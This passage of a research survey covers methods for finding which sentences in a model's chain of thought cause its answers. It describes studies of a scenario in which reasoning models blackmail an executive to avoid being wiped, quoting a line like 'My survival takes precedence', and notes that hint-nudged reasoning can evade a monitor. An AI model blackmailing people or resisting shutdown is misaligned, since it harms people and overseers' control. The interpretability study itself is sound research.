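One of the ten problems is to find how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. The right answer is 19, because each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four bits, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. The obvious but wrong answer is 5 × 4 = 20, which includes that zero.

The chain of thought went as follows:

- **Sentences 2 to 11:** The model multiplies 5 by 4 and gets 20 bits.
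- **Sentence 12:** It decides to check this, and mentions leading zeros as a possible problem.
- **Sentence 13:** It suggests converting the number to decimal and then finding how many bits that takes.
- **Sentences 14 to 33:** It works out that the number is 419,430.
- **Sentences 34 to 41:** This is between 2^18 = 262,144 and 2^19 = 524,288, so it needs 19 bits.
- **Sentences 42 to 63:** It notices the conflict with 20, repeats both calculations and gets 19 again.
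- **Sentence 66:** It suggests that the difference comes from leading zeros.

Under resampling, expected accuracy fell between sentences 6 and 12 as the model became more likely to answer 20. It then rose sharply at sentence 13, which had the highest importance in the chain. Sentence 13 contains no calculation or answer. It raises accuracy through the work that follows, so a model forced to answer right after it still gets the problem wrong.

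Bogdan and colleagues list five alternatives the model wrote in place of sentence 13. The two that led to the right answer were "Let me try converting the number to decimal first..." and "Let me try converting the number step by step". The other three led to wrong answers, including one that began to convert the first few digits to binary, which might have exposed the leading zero directly. The first successful alternative proposes the same plan as sentence 13 in different words, so the plan probably matters more than the phrasing.

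Receiver heads divided the chain into stages. They attended strongly to sentence 20, where the model starts computing the terms, to sentence 34, which gives the formula for the number of bits, and to sentence 42, where it recalls its earlier answer. Bogdan and Macar don't include sentence 13 among their examples.

Blocking attention revealed links between more distant sentences. Sentence 12 influenced sentence 43, which states the conflicting result of 19 bits, and sentence 66, which explains it. The decimal value in sentence 32 influenced the decision in sentence 46 to check the arithmetic and the confirmation in sentence 59. The researchers tentatively call this pattern of proposal, conflict and resolution a circuit in the chain of thought. The term is used more loosely here than in earlier sections, since the circuit's parts are sentences and nobody has traced the components that connect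 them.

The transcript is also messier than this account. After sentence 66, the model returns to 5 × 4 = 20 and writes a question about which answer is correct. Resampled continuations were not always right until sentence 74.

### Does an anchor matter if the model can start again?

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) questions how much such turning points matter. Continuing from a good sentence gives the model the benefit of all the tokens already written. A fair comparison would let it start again from the question and use the same total number of tokens. With this control, the researchers found only 1 case out of 178 in which a sentence had value that a fresh attempt couldn't match.

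The two results are compatible, because sentence 13 can determine where one particular chain ends up even if the model would reach the right answer just as often by starting over. The effect of sentence 13 matters for explaining why a model gave a certain answer. The restart control is more relevant to improving accuracy by saving good beginnings, and it suggests that this would help little.

### Ideas that come back after removal

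Models often repeat themselves, which complicates resampling. If an experimenter removes an idea and the model writes it again five sentences later, the outcome may stay the same even though the idea was essential. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling wherever the idea returned, until it stayed out of the rest of the chain. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of rounds this took. They then compared outcomes between chains without the idea and chains that kept the original sentence.

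They applied this to a scenario from a 2025 Anthropic study by Lynch and colleagues. A model plays Alex, a company's AI assistant, and reads in company emails that an executive named Kyle is having an affair and will wipe Alex at 5 pm. Some models respond by threatening to expose the affair. The researchers took 20 chains that led to blackmail from each of four open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, and generated 100 continuations per sentence.

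Statements in some chains such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" were the easiest to remove, usually within one to four rounds. Removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by a KL divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the threat had more influence. By the simpler measure, which doesn't repeat the removal, all types of sentence had about equal influence.

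Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival look more like justifications than causes. They present this as a null result for one scenario and acknowledge that the network could represent a motive without writing it down.

### Edits foreign to the model

Many tests in earlier sections insert text that an experimenter or another model wrote. Macar and colleagues call an edit off-policy if the model would be unlikely to write it at that point, and on-policy if it plausibly could. To make an on-policy edit, they had the model write many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning, such as doubt about the plan.

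They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts into chains that were heading for blackmail or for whistleblowing. Off-policy sentences had close to no effect on the final decision. On-policy ones had much larger effects, and for some types of sentence blackmail or whistleblowing stopped completely. The immediate response in the text differed less:

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: no response | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no response | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
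|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Same model, another chain | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Same model, same point in the chain | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, sentences the model had not written changed its plan in the next few lines almost as often as its own sentences did. They hardly affected the final decision, so the model must often have returned to its original plan. Kang and colleagues found something similar with sums, where the model usually corrected an altered digit.

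The content of the sentences may explain part of the difference. A sentence the model writes in context can refer to details of the case, while a stock phrase such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this" can't. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a sentence's origin matters when its content is the same. It still gives good reason to doubt a finding that written reasoning has no effect when that finding rests only on inserted text.

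### A hint that works gradually

Macar and colleagues also studied hints that never appear in the chain. They gave exam questions to a 14-billion-parameter version of R1, along with a note that a professor favours a certain wrong answer. They selected 40 questions where the hint raised the chance of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose one chain that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

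They then removed the hint from the question, gave the model the first sentence of the chain, and let it finish the chain 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. This extends the test by Zaman and Srivastava, who separated a hint's direct effect from its effect through the text.

The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence causing most of the change. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". At each step, the hint makes certain facts or doubts a little more likely to appear, and the bias accumulates. Across all their chains, "Wait" appeared 30% less often with a hint, so the model apparently reconsidered less.

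Some rise is inevitable, because a chain that ends in the hinted answer will eventually state it. But the gradual increase before that point is evidence against the simple account in which the model settles on the professor's answer and then invents reasons for it, though only for chains like these. The gradual increase would also make such a chain hard for a monitor to catch, because no sentence in it has to be false.

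The same approach can reveal bias across many chains. In another experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job applicant. The researchers varied only the applicant's name, generated 500 chains for each version of eight applications, and resampled once from every sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and measured how much each group changed the chance of an interview. Calling the applicant overqualified, for example, often led to a rejection.

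The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a no 99% of the time but had a tiny causal effect on the decision, because the earlier text had already determined it. Counting which sentences accompany an outcome would not have revealed how small the effect was. Sentences that favoured an applicant appeared at different rates for names typical of Black women and names typical of white men, and these differences correlated with the model's bias (a correlation of 0.25). No single chain could show this pattern, since each may look like a reasonable assessment.

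### A cheaper map of one chain

Resampling takes a lot of compute. A chain of 144 sentences, with 100 continuations for each, needs 14,400 continuations. If half the original chain remains to be generated each time, on average, studying one answer takes about 30 million generated tokens. Macar and colleagues therefore consider the method better suited to research than to live monitoring, and suggest resampling only at selected points.

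Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, propose a cheaper method called AttriCoT. It divides the question and the output into units, usually sentences or steps, and removes one at a time. The model then reads the remaining text once, without generating anything, and the researchers record how probable it finds each later unit. They fit these results to a linear causal model:

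S(t) = γ(t) + Σ α(s, t) × x(s) + Σ β(r, t) × y(r)

S(t) is the average log-probability of the tokens in unit t. The variable x(s) is 1 if unit s of the question is present and 0 if it is missing, and y(r) is defined the same way for an earlier unit r of the output. The coefficients α and β measure how much these units influence S(t), and γ(t) is the value of S(t) when all earlier units are missing. If S(t) is −0.5 with the full text and −1.3 without sentence 12, then sentence 12 has an influence of 0.8 on unit t.

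For a question with six sentences and a chain with 144, AttriCoT would need about 150 passes over the text, compared with 14,400 generated continuations. However, it measures only how much the existing text depends on its earlier parts, not what the model would have written instead. Wei and colleagues call this dependence local causality, to distinguish it from effects on the distribution of chains and from mechanisms inside the network.

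They tested each method by removing the units it ranked as most influential, up to a fifth of the earlier text, and measuring how far the log-probability of a later unit fell. A larger area under the resulting curve means a better ranking. These are the scores on school-level word problems:

| Model | AttriCoT | Blocked attention | Best ranking by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 231.0 | 195.6 | 135.8 |
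| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 216.7 | 181.8 | 153.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 138.6 | 123.4 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 166.6 | 161.3 | 72.1 |

AttriCoT beat the stronger version of the blocking method by 3% to 19%. On logic puzzles the two were nearly equal, and blocking was slightly ahead for one model. The test also favours AttriCoT because it measures the quantity that AttriCoT fits, while the blocking method measures changes in the whole distribution over possible tokens. The language models' poor scores suggest that reading a chain is an unreliable way to judge which steps depended on which.

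Removing one unit at a time can make a number look unimportant if it appears twice in the chain. Kang and colleagues had the same problem when they altered one copy at a time. An enhanced version of AttriCoT also removes pairs of units, but the linear equation adds up their separate effects, so it can't represent one copy making up for the loss of the other. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that linear equations limit what their method can express.

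### Gradients through sampled text

These methods give little information about the network's components. The blog post *Circuit discovery through chain of thought using policy gradients* proposes using a formula from reinforcement learning to find circuits across a sampled chain of thought.

Imagine a dial z for each component. At 1, the component works normally. At 0, it takes the value it would have on an altered prompt. The aim is to find out how turning the dial changes the average outcome over many chains. The score-function estimator gives this as:

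d/dz E[R] = E[R × d/dz log p(chain)]

E is the average over sampled chains, and R is the outcome of a chain, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. log p(chain) is the sum of the log-probabilities of all the chain's tokens. The formula avoids the missing gradient because it differentiates the probability of choosing each token, which changes smoothly, rather than the choice itself.

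For example, suppose a model writes "Alternatively" in half of its chains, and is right in 80% of the chains with this word and 30% of the others. Turning the dial raises the probability of the word at a rate of 0.4, so accuracy should rise at a rate of 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.2. In the estimator, a right answer with the word counts as 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, a right answer without it as −0.8, and a wrong answer as 0. These cases make up 40%, 15% and 45% of the chains, so the average is also 0.32 − 0.12 = 0.2.

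The individual values are much larger than their average, which is the problem of variance. Their standard deviation is 0.56, so 100 chains would give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.06, which is precise enough for one word. But a component affects the probability of every token, mostly in ways unrelated to the outcome. If 4,000 tokens each added as much independent noise, the same precision would require 4,000 times as many chains. Most tokens would add less noise because the model gives them a probability close to 1, but the total still grows with the length of the chain.

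Reinforcement learning copes with this kind of noise because training only needs its many small adjustments to improve the model on average. Finding a circuit, however, requires a reliable score for each component, and such scores can be too coarse even within a single pass. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes a prompt for which a gradient-based method failed to find a circuit that reproduced GPT-2 Small's behaviour, although it found small, accurate ones for rewordings of the same prompt.

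A commenter on the post raised the related objection that small changes early in a long chain may have consequences too unpredictable for any gradient to describe well. The author replied that if chains are that chaotic, no method can estimate the average effect well. If the noise comes only from the estimator, it might work better to compare many chains generated with a component on against many generated with it off. This would apply resampling to a component instead of a sentence. The author hadn't implemented the proposal, so it is unknown whether it works.

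### Joining graphs along a chain

Another approach connects ordinary attribution graphs. *GraphGhost* (Dai, Long and colleagues, 2025) first builds a graph for the final answer token. If that graph shows that the answer depended on a number the model wrote earlier, *GraphGhost* builds a graph for that number too. It continues backwards until it reaches tokens from the question, then merges all the graphs into one.

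Dai and colleagues first tried circuit tracing on a five-layer transformer they trained to find shortest paths between numbered points. In one case, the third layer combined points 4 and 5 into a representation of the connection between them, and the model then predicted 5 as the next point after 4. They then applied the merged graphs to language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

For a word problem with the answer 14, the graph linked the answer to numbers that Qwen3-0.6B had copied from the question. It also included the step numbers 1 to 4, which probably reflected the layout of the text more than the calculation. Across many problems, the tokens with the most connections included spaces, full stops and the word "the". The combined graph treats every occurrence of a token in a given layer as the same node, so common tokens collect more connections.

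Merging also loses information. The graph for a single problem records whether a connection exists but not how strong it is. If token A influenced B and B influenced C, the part of B's computation that came from A may not be the part that C used, so a path from A to C in the merged graph doesn't prove that A influenced C. Interventions can test this, and Dai and colleagues report that disturbing important nodes changed the models' reasoning.

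*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) starts from influence between tokens and keeps the weights. Its method, CAGE, traces influence from the question through the written steps to the answer, whereas earlier methods counted only the question's direct influence on each token. But CAGE's weights can't be negative, so it can't represent a sentence that makes a later one less likely. For example, in one of the chains that Bogdan and colleagues studied, stating a total reduced the chance of a later recheck by 22 percentage points.

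Both methods describe only the chain the model wrote, not others it might have written. They are also slow or simplify what the network does. GraphGhost took between half an hour and three hours per problem on a high-end graphics processor, even for these small models.

### Does sentence-level analysis take the text at its word?

A critic could object that these methods rely on the text whose reliability is in question. One language model labels a sentence as a plan because it reads like one, and another classifies whether two sentences mean the same thing. Both classifications could be wrong if a reasoning model used words with meanings other than their ordinary ones.

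The measured effects don't depend on the ordinary meaning of the text, though the labels do. In the blackmail experiment, for example, resampling gave evidence that the models did not act to survive, although a reader who believed the chains would have concluded that they did. Bogdan and Macar would investigate why a model writes a given sentence at all before asking the usual question of why it left something out.

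The more serious limit is that an experimenter can only remove what the model wrote. When Macar and colleagues removed every statement about survival, the emails about the wipe were still in the prompt, and every later pass could attend to them. A representation of the threat could have made blackmail more likely without the model writing anything about the threat. Macar and colleagues reply that in complex situations a model has to write down its goals and conclusions, because the reasoning doesn't fit into one pass. That is a reasonable argument for a long plan, but a motive needs few steps and could easily stay unwritten. Testing for an unwritten motive would take probes or steering as well as resampling.

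Researchers could combine resampling with circuit methods by using resampling to find the few sentences where the outcome changes, then building attribution graphs for the tokens that begin them. In the base-16 problem, this would reduce 4,000 possible graphs to a handful around sentence 13. This approach would still miss influences spread thinly over the whole chain, such as the professor's hint.

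The table matches common research questions to the units and methods that suit them, along with what each is likely to miss.

| Research question | Unit | Method | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did the network compute this word or number? | One forward pass | Attribution graph, activation patching | Why the chain got to this point, and where else it could have gone |
| Did the network work out something it never wrote? | Activations at one or more positions | Probes, logit lens, activation patching | Information that the probe or lens can't read |
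| Which sentence changed the outcome of this chain? | Sentence | Resampling with and without the sentence | Unwritten computation, and ideas that return later |
| Which earlier steps does this step depend on? | Pair of sentences | Blocked attention, or removal with a linear causal model | Duplicate information, and responses to text the model wouldn't normally see |
| Did a stated reason affect the decision? | An idea, wherever it appears in a chain | Repeated resampling until the idea stays away | A motive that acts without appearing in the text |
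| How does a hint or a bias change the reasoning? | Distribution of chains | Moving partial chains to a prompt without the hint, or comparing groups of sentences | How the network represents the hint or bias |
| Through which tokens did information reach the answer? | Linked tokens in one chain | Merged attribution graphs | Other possible chains, and whether influence runs along the whole path |
| Which components affect the average outcome? | Network component across many chains | Score-function estimator, or resampling with the component on and off | Small effects hidden by noise; the estimator is still untested for this purpose |
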